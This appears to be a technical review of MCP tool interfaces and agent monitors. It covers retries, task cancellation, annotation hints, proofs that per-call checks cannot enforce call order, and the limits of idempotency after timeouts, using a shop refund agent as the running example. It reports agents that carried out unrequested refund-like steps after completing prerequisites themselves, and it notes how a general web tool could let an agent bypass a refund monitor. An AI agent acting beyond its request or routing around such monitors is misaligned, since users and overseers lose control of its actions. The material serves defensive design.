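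These measures don't stop a legitimate client from repeating a request. Suppose the client sends the confirmed refund, loses the reply and resends the request a few seconds later. Both copies are genuine and neither has expired. The specification states this limit and requires any server that needs single use to enforce it itself. Körbächer suggests putting a unique identifier in the state and having the server record when it has been used. The server therefore still has to store state for operations where a repeat would do harm, even though the protocol is stateless.

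Developers can also create duplicates in their own code. Körbächer explains that the server's handler now starts again from the top on the retry instead of pausing to wait for an answer. If `issue_refund` notifies the accounts department before it asks for confirmation, the department could receive two notices. It is safer to make no changes until all the answers are in. A guard in the harness that blocks every second `issue_refund` could also block this legitimate retry.

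The server can't determine from the answer whether a person clicked "yes" or the client filled it in. According to the August roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026), ways to prove that a human is present are still under discussion.

### Long tasks, and why cancelling doesn't undo them

For calls that take minutes or hours, MCP has an optional extension called Tasks. The server replies to a call with a task ID and keeps working, and the client checks progress with `tasks/get`. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* defines five task statuses: working, input required, completed, cancelled and failed.

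Tasks could solve part of the timeout problem. If the connection breaks during a slow refund, the client can ask about the task later, even after a restart if it saved the task's ID. The server must not send an ID until the client can use it to look up the task. But if the network loses the reply that contains the ID, the client can't look up the task. An earlier version of Tasks let clients list tasks, but the maintainers removed this feature because, without sessions, they saw no safe way to limit which tasks each list would show.

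A task's "completed" status includes calls that returned a tool execution error. A "failed" status doesn't prove that the call had no effects, partly because a server may mark a task as failed once the task's time limit has passed.

A client that cancels a task is only asking the server to stop. The server must acknowledge the request but doesn't have to act on it, and the task may still end as completed. Suppose the shop starts a task that refunds 50 customers for late deliveries, then cancels it after 20 payments. Even if the server stops at once, 20 customers have their money. Recovering it would take compensation, a further action meant to cancel an earlier one's effect, such as a new charge for each refund. The extension has no method for this. It also lets the client delete everything it has stored about a task as soon as it sends the cancellation. A client that deleted the task ID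 would lose an obvious way to find out what the task had done before it stopped.

Under the roadmap, Tasks would eventually move into the core protocol. The roadmap also includes a warning that MCP's mechanisms for unfinished work might end up with different models of cancellation.

### Four hints about behaviour

Of all the parts of MCP, annotations come closest to describing a tool's effects. A March 2026 post by the MCP maintainers explains the four behavioural hints, their defaults and what a client might do with each.

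| Hint | Question | Default | If true, a client might |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | false | skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Could its changes destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | true | show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to call again with the same arguments? | false | retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with an open set of outside entities? | true | check its output for untrusted content |

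A client that follows the default annotation values should treat a tool without annotations as one that can destroy data and isn't safe to repeat. These defaults often apply, because many servers set no annotations.

The original `issue_refund` should have `idempotentHint` set to false. If the developer adds an idempotency key to its arguments, the hint should be true, because a repeated call with the same arguments then has the same key. None of the four hints refers to another tool, so the developer can't use them to state that `check_policy` comes before `issue_refund`.

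Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides which servers to trust. This rule was a compromise. During the original review, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers.

The maintainers see several uses for hints. A client can let read-only tools from a trusted server run without confirmation and ask the user before running destructive ones. A company can rely on hints from its own servers more than on hints from unknown servers. A guard can also use hints to enforce rules such as "no destructive tools without approval". As of March, much of this was still only a possibility. No MCP client let users filter tools by their annotations, and the closest equivalent in production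 was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had switched on.

Hints can't make a model resist prompt injection, and a dishonest server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. A hint about one tool also can't show how risky that tool becomes when combined with others. The maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox to guarantee that a tool won't leak data.

They summarise this as the difference between a hint and a contract. A hint informs a decision and should still be useful if some servers set it incorrectly. A contract enforces something, so it belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime. By that test, `idempotentHint` looks more like a contract than its name suggests. If a harness retries a refund because the hint is set to `true`, but the tool isn't idempotent, the customer gets two refunds. The shop should probably rely on the hint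 only if the payment service also guarantees that repeated requests are harmless.

In March, five proposals for new annotations or closely related features were open. Two were drafts, one on trust and sensitive data and the other on governance and user experience. Three were at the earlier "proposal" stage: `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`. None of the titles mentions order or recovery. A new interest group is considering the proposals together, though its page on the Model Context Protocol site gives their number as six. The group will also discuss whether tools should attach annotations to their responses. Such an annotation could in principle show whether a failed call had changed anything, which is close to what Wang wants from the interface.

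New behavioural hints don't seem imminent. The July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) contains none, and the August roadmap doesn't list the hints among its planned deliverables. The roadmap's item on annotations concerns labels for the audience and priority of content, which the maintainers may drop if nobody finds them useful. Proposals outside the roadmap's priorities are likely to take longer.

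### Requirements, recommendations and gaps

| Subject | MCP requires | MCP recommends | Left to the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | a valid schema for each tool; validation by the server | showing inputs to the user before the call | whether the order is the right one and the amount is owed |
| Results | structured results that match the output schema, if there is one | validation by the client | connecting one tool's result to another's arguments |
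| Errors | separate formats for the two kinds | timeouts; passing execution errors to the model | finding out whether a failed call took effect |
| Tool list | no variation by connection or as a side effect of other requests on it | a stable order | which tools the model may use at each stage |
| Handles | nothing specific | opaque strings, a check on the caller each time, a stated lifetime | storing the state and checking that earlier steps happened |
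| Input-required retries | distrust of returned state; protection where tampering matters; server-side enforcement where state must be single-use | ties to the user and the request; a short expiry | deciding what needs single use; avoiding effects before the answer arrives |
| Tasks (extension) | a task that the client can look up before it receives the ID; acknowledgement of cancellations | saving task IDs | whether work stops; undoing what it has already done |
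| Annotations | distrust of hints from untrusted servers | nothing specific | which servers to trust and how to act on a hint |
| User control | no particular interface | a person who can refuse calls; confirmation of sensitive ones | when to ask, and whether a person really answered |
| Order and repetition of separate calls | no general rule | nothing beyond the advice on handles | order rules, idempotency keys and compensation |

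## Theory: why checking each call cannot fix the order of calls

An MCP server can make `issue_refund` wait for an approval by looking the approval up in its records. A schema for `issue_refund` can't do this alone, even in a richer version of JSON Schema. The same limit applies to any check whose only input is the current call, however strict or sophisticated the check is, and this can be proved in a few lines.

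### The closure argument

Let *S* be the set of calls that a check accepts. If the check looks at each call alone, it accepts a trace exactly when every call in the trace belongs to *S*, so the accepted traces are all the finite sequences of calls from *S*. Whether a call belongs to *S* does not depend on its position in the trace or on how often it occurs. If you reorder, repeat or drop calls in an accepted trace, the check therefore accepts the result too, which means that the set of accepted traces is closed under these operations.

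This rules out both kinds of order rule that the shop needs:

- **"*a* before *b*".** The check would have to accept the trace *ab* and reject *ba*. But if it accepts *ab*, then *a* and *b* are both in *S*, so it accepts *ba*.
- **"*a* at most once".** The check would have to accept *a* and reject *aa*. But if it accepts *a*, then *a* is in *S*, so it accepts *aa*.

The only way for a per-call check to avoid this problem is to reject a call everywhere. For example, a schema that accepts no refunds will never let through an early refund or a second one. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, rule out this option in their version of the result by considering permissive checks, which accept every action that would be harmless by itself. They prove that a check that depends only on the current action and a fixed list of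 allowed actions can't always be both safe and permissive. In their example, an agent investigating a failed software release may select an unreviewed version of the software and may direct customer traffic to the selected version, but it mustn't do both without a review in between. Either action is harmless alone, so a permissive check has to accept both, even when no review happens between them.

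Ordinary schema validation is a check of this kind. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026), a method for improving tool calls, writes its validator as a formula with only two inputs, the model's output and the tool's schema. Constrained decoding applies the same test earlier, while the model is generating the call. The argument also applies to a second language model that reviews every call, if it receives each call without the history.

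In the refund example, suppose the assistant knows all the arguments from the start: order A1042, damaged, 4,000 cents, and the text of the email. It has four distinct calls to make, which it can arrange in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Every one of them is schema-valid. Both look-ups come before the refund in 8 of the 24, and the refund comes before the email in 12. Only 2 satisfy both rules:

1. `find_order`, `check_policy`, `issue_refund`, `email_customer`
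2. `check_policy`, `find_order`, `issue_refund`, `email_customer`

If calls can repeat, there are 256 schema-valid traces of four calls, including one that pays four refunds. The figure of 2 in 24 measures how much of the job the schemas leave to the model. It doesn't estimate how often an agent would get the order right, because an agent doesn't order its calls at random.

### Notations that can express order

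Programming-language researchers worked on this problem long before there were language-model agents. In 1986 Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini introduced typestate, which makes the operations available on an object depend on its current state. With typestate, order A1042 would start as "unchecked". `issue_refund` would become available when the order was "approved" and unavailable once it was "refunded".

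Session types, which Kohei Honda introduced in 1993 and developed with colleagues, describe the order of messages in a whole conversation. A session type for the refund might read: send `find_order`, receive the details, send `check_policy`, receive "allowed" or "refused", and after "allowed" send `issue_refund`, receive a receipt, send `email_customer` and stop. This version allows only one of the two correct orders for the look-ups. Allowing both would require an extra branch at the start.

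These types give strong guarantees when every participant is a program that a compiler can check. *What is a Good Projection?* (2026) proves the usual ones for protocols with several participants: every step of the running system is a step of the protocol, the system can always move when the protocol can, and the participants never get stuck waiting for one another. But nobody can type-check a language model, so software has to enforce the model's side of the protocol while the model runs, as Sikaroudi points out in *Concordat* (2026). Bollig, Függer and Nowak, in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026), handle this by reasoning about the coordination between agents separately from the models. They prove that their coordination programs can't deadlock, even when the workflow is generated during the run, but they don't prove that a model fills in the right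 amount.

Effect systems, which come from 1988 work by John Lucassen and David Gifford, label each piece of code with the parts of memory it reads and writes, so that a compiler can tell which pieces it may reorder. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) applies the idea to tools by having each one declare whether it computes, reads, writes or does something irreversible, whether it is idempotent, and which resources it touches. `find_order` and `check_policy` only read the records for A1042, so they can run in either order. `issue_refund` changes those records, so its position relative to the other two can't safely change.

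That explains why exactly two of the 24 orders are correct, except for the position of the email. A refund and an email touch different resources, a payment and an inbox, so the labels alone would let them swap places too. The refund has to come first because the shop doesn't want to promise money it hasn't sent, and somebody has to write that rule down. Labels can also show that the order of two calls matters without showing which order is right. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore add general rules, for example that an agent must read a resource before changing it and must never repeat a write that isn't idempotent. Their verifier applies these rules by replaying the whole trace.

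Temporal logic states rules about sequences directly, with operators such as "before", "always" and "eventually". Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write such rules over the typed signatures of tools and test them against a record of each call, its arguments, its result and its position. The language of Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, can also compare one call's result with another call's arguments, which no input schema can do. In a simplified form of their notation, the shop's policy rule would be:

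```
before( issue_refund(order_id = o1, amount_cents = x), True,
        p: check_policy(order_id = o2),
        o1 == o2 && allowed(output(p)) && x <= max_cents(output(p)) )
```

Their system, Agent-C, adds each proposed call to the trace so far and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula. It then passes the formula to a solver, a program that decides whether such formulas can be true. If the solver finds a violation, Agent-C discards the call before it runs and has the model generate another. The call still has to pass a type check, but the check that enforces order takes the whole trace as input.

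### How much history a monitor needs

A monitor that checks order rules has to record something about the past, but often not much. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes such monitors as security automata, which have a set of states and transitions between them. Before each step of the program, the monitor looks for a transition from its current state that fits the step. If there is one, the monitor takes it and the program continues; otherwise, the monitor stops the program. Schneider's simplest example, a ban on sending messages after reading a file, needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read".

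The shop's three rules also need very little. The monitor can allow the look-ups and the email at any time, and allow `issue_refund` only if both look-ups have returned and no refund or email has gone out for this order. An early email is acceptable as long as no refund follows it, since the assistant has to be able to tell a customer that the shop has refused. (Taken literally, the rules would also prevent the shop from paying a customer after emailing to ask for a photo. A real shop would have to specify which emails count.)

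This monitor needs to know which tools the agent has used for the order, but not in what sequence. In *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, Fong (2004) studied monitors of this kind and ranked rules by the information needed to enforce them. The lowest-ranked rules require no memory, and by the closure argument, schemas can enforce only these. Monitors that record the set of past events can enforce strictly more rules, and monitors that record the full history can enforce strictly more than those.

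Suppose the shop adds a rule that the assistant must check the policy again after any change to an order. The rule allows "change, check, refund" but not "check, change, refund". Just before the refund, the set of past events is the same in both traces, so a monitor that records only this set must either allow both refunds or block both. To enforce the rule, it would need to record whether the latest check came after the latest change.

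Zhu and Wang prove a safety theorem for a more elaborate monitor, which also checks every change the agent makes to its own plan. Every trace the monitor allows stays within the set the user approved and avoids forbidden states. The theorem assumes that every effect passes through the monitor, that the action it checks is the action that runs, that its model of the world covers the relevant effects, and that nothing can change between the check and the action. Zhu and Wang say their proof doesn't show that any real program meets these assumptions. If the refund assistant also had a general tool for sending web requests, it might be able to reach the payment service without calling `issue_refund`, and the monitor would miss the payment even though it correctly checked every call it received.

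### What stopping a run cannot achieve

Even a monitor with a perfect record of the past can't enforce every rule about sequences. Schneider proves that a monitor that acts only by stopping the program can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. A run breaks such a rule at a definite point, and nothing later can repair it. "Never pay a refund before checking the policy" is a safety property, and the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program when it tries to pay a refund before the check.

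"The customer eventually gets an email" is different because a monitor can never detect a violation. However long a run has gone on without the email, the assistant could still send it on the next step. Schneider makes the same point about a shop that takes payment for a service. A monitor can stop the shop from doing anything else until it delivers the service, but can't make it deliver.

A deadline turns the rule into a safety property but doesn't ensure that the customer gets the email. If the email must go out within ten calls of the refund, the monitor can prevent a violation by halting the assistant before it makes another call, but the customer still has no email. If the deadline is ten minutes, halting the assistant doesn't even prevent a violation, because time keeps passing.

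Most guards for agents return an error and let the model try something else. Schneider also considers this variation and finds that it doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules. Jay Ligatti and colleagues enlarged that set with edit automata, which can also suppress actions and insert new ones. According to *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), edit automata can enforce some "eventually" rules, but versions with finitely many states can't even enforce every rule that a finite automaton can recognise.

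For the refund, an edit automaton could hold back an early email until the payment succeeds, drop a second refund, and send a standard email itself if the assistant tries to finish without one. This would often work well, but every call must return a result to the model, so someone has to decide what the harness reports about an email it is holding. Someone must also design each intervention. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) cites Nataliia Bielova's objection that the person who writes the rule must work out by hand where an edit automaton should suppress or insert actions.

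Agent systems often control the end of the run as a weaker substitute for "eventually". *MENTOR* (2026) treats finishing as a call named `done` and blocks it while any obligation remains. Agent-C marks a run as ending in error if calls may still be pending. Sikaroudi's library, Concordat, rejects any protocol that has a dead end, so the agent always has a legal way to finish. None of these methods can make the model finish legally, and a run can still use up its budget first.

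### Three ways to build order into the interface

Someone who favours typed interfaces could reply that the four refund tools are badly designed. Developers can build order into an interface by putting the whole transaction in one tool, by making a later tool require an unguessable token from an earlier one, or by changing the list of tools as the job proceeds. The table shows which of the shop's rules each design enforces. It has two columns for tokens because the rules they enforce depend on whether the server records their use.

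| Rule | One tool | Signed token, no record | Token with a record of use | Changing tool list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ups before refund | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Refund before email | yes | yes, if the email tool demands a receipt | yes, if the email tool demands a receipt | yes |
| Only one refund | no, unless the server keeps a record | no | one per approval | one per run |
| Email eventually sent | yes, if the code finishes | no | no | no |

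With a single `refund_order` tool, the server's code, not the agent, controls the fixed sequence. The closure argument still applies to the calls the agent makes, because `refund_order` followed by `refund_order` is a valid trace. To prevent a second payment, the server has to keep a record of the first. The developer also has to write code to recover from a crash between the payment and the email.

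A less rigid version lets the agent submit its whole plan as one list. JSON Schema can require particular items at particular positions in a list, so a schema that checks the whole plan can require `check_policy` to come before `issue_refund`. Kovalenko and Redchych's "tool programs" make such plans practical by letting a later call refer to a field in an earlier call's result, so the refund could take its amount straight from the policy check. The software that runs the plan has to run the calls in the listed order, and the model has to write the whole plan before it has any results. The model can also submit the same plan twice.

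Tokens get around the closure argument. The count of 24 orders assumed that the assistant knew every call's arguments from the start. If `issue_refund` requires an approval that only `check_policy` can produce, the assistant can't write a valid refund call until the check has returned. The server doesn't need to store the approval, because `check_policy` could sign the order number and the maximum amount with a secret key, and `issue_refund` could verify the signature. A check with no memory of earlier calls would then enforce "policy before refund", because the refund call includes evidence that the policy check came first. Fong similarly noticed that if every event includes its position in the sequence, a monitor that records only the set of events can enforce everything that a monitor with the full history can.

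However, a signature can prove only that something has happened, so it can't rule out an earlier refund or the shop's cancellation of the approval. The server has to keep a record to catch these cases, as with MCP's `requestState`. That record still allows one refund per approval, so `check_policy` must also refuse to approve an order that the shop has already refunded. And each rule adds an argument. If `email_customer` requires a receipt from `issue_refund`, the assistant can't write to a customer whose refund the shop refused, unless `check_policy` issues a refusal number too.

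When the tool list changes with the state of the job, as in Concordat, the set *S* is different at each step, so an argument about a fixed *S* no longer applies. The developer marks each tool with the state in which it is legal and the state it leads to. Sikaroudi's example is a refund agent that must verify the customer's identity, propose an amount and wait for a person to approve it. On each turn, the model receives only the tools that are legal at that point and can make one call at a time. The library rejects any other call before it has an effect. Concordat also checks agents that other developers build on top of the refund agent. If someone adds an `instant_refund` tool that skips the approval, the library rejects the new agent as soon as it is defined and lists the missing steps.

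The harness has to enforce the sequence of calls, since MCP servers may no longer change their tool lists in this way. Changing the list can confuse the model. In Concordat's first live run, a model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that produced it was no longer listed. Sikaroudi then added an explanation to the system prompt and a note of the allowed actions after every result. The harness's record may also cover only one run, so a customer who opened a second conversation could get a second refund unless the shop stored the state with the order.

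An action can also be taken in the correct order without anyone having wanted it. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a gate refused dozens of repeated calls, but agents that were asked for a step before its prerequisites were met sometimes completed the prerequisites themselves and then carried out the step. The gate allowed each call because it was legal at that moment. The lamp shop's agent could likewise issue a refund to a customer who asked only whether one was possible, making two proper look-ups first and sending an accurate email afterwards.

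## Theory: what an agent can know after a call fails

A monitor that enforces order rules needs a record of what has happened, and a timeout leaves a gap in that record. In the refund run, the service had paid the refund and the network had lost the reply. The assistant would have seen the same timeout if the request had never reached the service, or if it had been stuck in a queue to be paid later.

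A read-back can't always distinguish these cases. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a test of how agents handle timeouts, treats an empty list of past actions as consistent with all three, because the records may lag behind the actions.

### Same observation, no shared safe action

Wang states the problem as a condition. Let *h* and *h′* be two possible histories. Let *O(h)* be what the agent observes after *h*, and let *A(h)* be the set of next actions that are safe after *h* and acceptable under the task's rules. No agent can guarantee a correct next step when

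*O(h)* = *O(h′)* and *A(h)* ∩ *A(h′)* = ∅.

The two histories look the same to the assistant, but no next action is safe in both. Suppose the shop requires the assistant to settle every refund immediately. The assistant must then resend the request if it never arrived, but must not resend it if the service has already paid.

The proof relies on the agent choosing its next action from what it has observed. Both histories look the same to the agent, so it chooses in the same way after both, and any action it picks is unsafe after at least one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help. Since no action is safe after both histories, the probabilities of acting safely after *h* and after *h′* add up to at most one. An agent that acts safely 95% of the time after one history does so at most 5% of the time after the other. It could still do well on average if the first history is much more common,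 but the shop would have no guarantee of a safe action.

Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, proves a general version of this argument for systems of communicating computers: if an agent may act only when some fact is true, it must know that fact before it acts. For example, a cash machine may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. If it loses its connection to the bank, it has to refuse even Alice, who has plenty, because it can't distinguish her account from an empty one. Similarly, a refund assistant that must never pay twice can't retry after a timeout until it knows that the first payment didn't go through.

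Whether Wang's condition holds depends on what the task allows. If the shop lets the assistant stop and hand over to a colleague, doing so is acceptable in every case, so the condition no longer holds. The table below, adapted from the scoring rules of Liu and colleagues, shows how many refunds the customer receives. The first row assumes that the original request carried an idempotency key that the service honours.

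| Next action | Request never arrived | Paid, reply lost | Still on its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send again with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Send again with a new key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Stop and report success | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop and report that the outcome is unknown | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first row has a 1 in every column. The last two rows show the same amounts, but reporting success would be false if the request never arrived.

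An agent can also wait and check again. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ADF-EA*, a Huawei system for agents that control physical devices, prove a limit that holds even then. They assume that the service can neither recognise nor undo duplicates, and that the two histories look the same however long the agent waits or reads. Under these assumptions, no agent can guarantee all three of the following: it never falsely claims to have finished, it never duplicates the effect, and it eventually finishes in both histories. To finish in the history where nothing happened, the agent must eventually try again. Because the other history looks the same, it will try again at the same point there and duplicate the effect. The result also holds for an agent that acts randomly, since if it is certain to try again eventually in one history, it is certain to do so in the other.

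### Two ways out

Wang's condition has two parts, and an interface can remove either of them.

A tool interface can help an agent distinguish between the possible histories behind a failed call by exposing more of the service's state. For refunds, this could be a status query that looks up the original request and returns "paid", "pending" or "failed, and will never pay". The service must return the last status only if the original request can no longer result in a payment. A list of past refunds is less informative because it shows only payments already recorded.

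The interface can also make one action safe after every history, without revealing which history occurred. An idempotency key does this, as does a conditional request such as "pay 40 dollars only if the total refunded on A1042 is still zero". If the original request and the retry both carry this condition, the service carries out whichever arrives first and rejects the other.

The HTTP standard has long allowed a client to automatically repeat a request whose method isn't idempotent only if the client knows that repeating this request is harmless or can detect that the original never took effect. Liu and colleagues judge agents by much the same rule. They count a retry as justified if a valid key protects it, or if the original attempt has ended without an effect in every case that fits the evidence. They mark any other retry as unsupported, even if it happens to pay only once.

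Wang then tests both kinds of interface with real models. The theory does not establish how often each one is needed, and a sufficiently cautious model may avoid some of the errors without help.

### Why checking first is not enough

The most natural policy after a timeout is to check whether the refund went through and resend the request only if it didn't. This policy can fail if the original request is still on its way.

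Suppose `find_order` now lists past refunds without delay, but `issue_refund` still doesn't accept a key. The assistant takes the same actions in both columns below.

| Seconds | Assistant | If the request never arrived | If the request is delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | sends the refund request | the network loses it | it gets stuck in a queue |
| 30 | receives a timeout | no payment | no payment yet |
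| 35 | checks past refunds | empty list | empty list |
| 40 | sends the request again | service pays 40 dollars | service pays 40 dollars |
| 45 | emails the customer | correct | correct so far |
| 90 | has finished | nothing happens | service pays another 40 dollars |

In the right-hand column, the assistant checked before retrying, and its email was accurate when sent. The duplicate appeared 45 seconds later, when no one was checking for it.

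The assistant could have waited longer, but Li proves that no fixed wait is long enough. Suppose a call times out on a write, such as a payment, that isn't idempotent and accepts no key. The request may never take effect, or it may take effect after a further delay *δ*. A new payment takes a time *λ* to appear when the agent checks. Take any policy that acts only on what it observes and always completes the write within a time *T* of the timeout when the request never takes effect. If *δ* is greater than *T* + *λ*, that policy always produces a duplicate when the request takes effect late.

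The proof compares the two worlds up to the retry. In the first world, the job gets done only if the policy sends the request again, so it must do this by time *T*. In the second world, the original request hasn't taken effect by then, so every check has returned the same answer as in the first, and the policy sends the request again there too. When the original arrives later, the service pays a second time.

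In the timeline, *T* is 10 seconds, *δ* is 60 and *λ* is zero. Li's condition on the delay is stricter than the proof needs. The worlds look the same until the original payment becomes visible, so *δ* + *λ* > *T* is enough. Slow records therefore make the problem worse, because a payment that landed before the retry may not show up in time to prevent the retry.

The result means that every policy can be defeated by some delay, but which delay depends on the policy. An assistant that waits an hour before its final check will handle a 60-second delay, but some longer delay will defeat it. Unless it knows an upper limit on the delay, it can't choose a waiting time that is always safe.

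A known limit on delays changes this. Suppose the payment service guarantees that no request will take effect more than 90 seconds after the timeout, and that new payments appear in its records within 20 seconds. The assistant can then wait until second 140 (30 + 90 + 20) and check the records once. If the refund is there, the assistant doesn't send another. If it isn't, the request can no longer take effect, so the assistant can safely try again.

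When there is a time limit, an agent can learn something from not receiving a message. Moses gives a similar example with computers that pass numbers along a network. If each message takes one tick of the clock and no computer is more than three steps away, a computer that has heard of no number larger than its own by the third tick knows that there isn't one. Without these facts about the network, it could never be sure.

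Few services publish such a limit, according to Li, and none of the simulated services in Li's benchmark does. An agent can assume a limit, but any request that takes longer will still cause a duplicate. In Li's tests with delays of up to two hours, some duplicates remained even when the agent assumed a one-hour limit.

### Why the same key is enough, and what the service has to do

Li's second result shows that an agent can make an effect happen exactly once by resending the same request with the same key until it gets a reply, if the service does three things: carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original outcome when it sees the key again, and resumes any interrupted batch where it stopped. This holds whether the original request never arrived, took effect without a reply, arrived late, completed only part of a batch or reached the service twice.

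The proof combines two simpler guarantees, that an action happens at most once and that it happens at least once. *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, an AWS guide for developers of cloud services, explains that each is fairly easy to provide alone. Sending a single request provides the first, and repeating the request until a reply confirms success provides the second. Making the action happen exactly once is harder. With an idempotency key, the service prevents a second effect, and the agent ensures the first by repeating the request until a reply confirms success.

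In the timeline, the assistant would send the key `refund-A1042` with both requests. The service would pay the refund at second 40. When the delayed original arrived at second 90, the service would recognise the key and pay nothing more. The assistant wouldn't need to find out which case it was in.

The original request must already have carried the key. If the assistant adds a key only after the timeout, the service cannot match the retry to the original, and Liu and colleagues count this as an unprotected retry. The key also has to identify the intended action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the action's type and contents, and the time period in which the action falls. A harness that recalculated this key for each attempt could get a different one if the retry fell in the next period. If the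 shop meant to pay the same customer 10 dollars twice within one period, both payments would have the same key and the service would make only one. It seems safer for the harness to create and save a key when it first decides to pay, then reuse it for every attempt.

Real services also meet Li's assumptions only partly. Stripe's documentation page *Idempotent requests* explains that v1, the older version of the company's payment API, may delete keys once they are at least 24 hours old. Stripe treats a request that reuses a deleted key as new. It also compares the details of a retry with those of the original request and returns an error if they differ, so a retry fails if the model has reworded a description. This prevents an accidental second payment, but the agent has to interpret the error.

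Server errors are harder to handle, because after some internal errors v1 can't confirm whether the payment went through, yet it saves the error as its reply to that key. An agent that followed Li's policy would then get the same error on every retry. It wouldn't pay twice while Stripe kept the key, but it wouldn't learn the outcome either. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to treat the outcome as undetermined and check Stripe's records and notifications. If they still don't know the outcome 24 hours after the original request, they should stop retrying with any key, old or new, and contact support if the records don't show what happened. The newer version, v2, is closer to Li's assumptions, because it tries to complete failed work when the client repeats a request, and its window is 30 days.

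### When every call succeeds and the job still fails

Keys and status queries solve problems that arise when an agent doesn't know how a call turned out. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) starts with a job that fails even though the agent knows the outcome of every call.

An agent has 1,500 euros to book a trip. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, but the total is 1,600 euros, 100 over budget. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the customer has paid 900 euros for a flight they won't use.

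Neither booking breaks the budget by itself, so a check on single calls would accept both. A guard that kept a running total could have blocked the second booking. But if that was the hotel, the customer would still be stuck with the flight. Booking the hotel first would have been safer, because the agent could have cancelled it when it found that the flight cost too much. The best solution is to learn both prices before booking anything. The agent needs tools that return a quote, or that temporarily hold a seat or room without a final commitment. A quote alone may not be enough if prices change quickly.

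Trofimov and Novikov place the trip in a catalogue of eight anomalies, patterns in which the effects a job leaves behind don't match how the job ended. Database researchers have long defined guarantees similarly, by listing the anomalies each one rules out. Trofimov and Novikov also distinguish what happened from what the agent knows, so a payment either happened or didn't, and "unknown" describes only the agent's information.

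| Anomaly | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | An agent pays an invoice, gets no reply and pays it again | an idempotency key |
| Missing committed effect | An order goes ahead on the assumption that a payment went through, but it didn't | a reliable status query |
| Orphaned compensation | An agent refunds a payment without knowing whether it ever happened | a refund tool that checks for the payment first |
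| Uncompensated residue | An agent abandons a trip but can't get the money back for the flight | quotes, holds or a working cancellation |
| Premature externalization | A company sends a job offer before the final approval, which it then denies | a way to hold the letter back |
| Contaminated speculation | One branch of a job sends invitations naming a room that another branch had reserved and later gives up | a record of which effects depend on which |
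| Conflicting externalization | Two coding agents publish incompatible changes to the same file, each starting from the same version | software that controls the order of updates |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws | control over who can see the offer, and when |

The first three anomalies correspond to the three risky things an agent can do when it doesn't know the outcome of a call: repeat it, carry on as if it had worked, or try to undo it. Waiting or asking for help causes no anomaly by itself. The next three concern how the parts of one job fit together, and the last two involve someone outside the job.

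The refund assistant could run into several of these. The double refund is a duplicated effect, and an email promising money before the payment has succeeded is a premature externalization. Charging the customer 40 dollars to fix a suspected double payment, without first checking that two payments had gone through, would be an orphaned compensation. Trofimov and Novikov classify it as one even if the guess turns out to be right, because the agent acted without evidence.

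Not every system should try to rule out all eight. An agent that negotiates for someone can't find out how the other side will react to an offer without making it, so it can't hold back every offer until the deal is certain. At best, it may be able to withdraw an offer afterwards.

### Four limits when the inside of a tool is hidden

Some of the remedies in the table need cooperation from the service behind the tool. Trofimov and Novikov identify four points where an agent and its harness can't provide a general guarantee by themselves, however well designed they are.

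1. **An unknown outcome.** After an ambiguous call, the agent needs something from the service that settles the outcome, such as a status query, a lasting confirmation or a retry that returns the original result. Otherwise, repeating the call risks a duplicate, carrying on risks a missing effect, undoing risks an orphaned compensation, and giving up risks leaving an effect behind. Waiting avoids all four but never finishes the job.

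2. **Conflicting changes that nobody can undo.** If two agents make irreversible changes and the result depends on which came first, there is no general way to repair the conflict afterwards. Something has to control the order beforehand. Two agents that edit a file with a full version history are in a better position, because one can go back and redo its change.

3. **Reactions by outsiders.** Once a supplier has seen an offer and started production, withdrawing the offer doesn't stop the factory. The agent's only reliable protection is to control what the supplier sees before the offer is final.

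4. **Several irreversible actions that must happen together.** If the harness crashes after booking the flight but before booking the hotel, it may be unable to complete the trip or to undo it. To prevent this, both services have to take part in a two-step protocol, in which each first promises that it can make the booking and holds it, and then both confirm. Atomix, a transaction system for agents, has this limit too.

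The paper presents these limits as consequences of its definitions and leaves formal proofs to later work. The first is well supported because Li and *ADF-EA* prove closely related statements. The fourth is a version of a well-known problem in distributed databases. The second and third seem hard to dispute in general, though a particular service may provide a way around them. For example, a supplier could agree not to start work until an offer has stood for a day.

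### Failures outside these results

The catalogue leaves out planning mistakes. If the agent books a flight to the wrong city, pays once and receives a valid ticket, none of the eight anomalies has occurred. Wang similarly doesn't claim that every failure comes from missing information. An agent can have a clear status query and still misread the answer.

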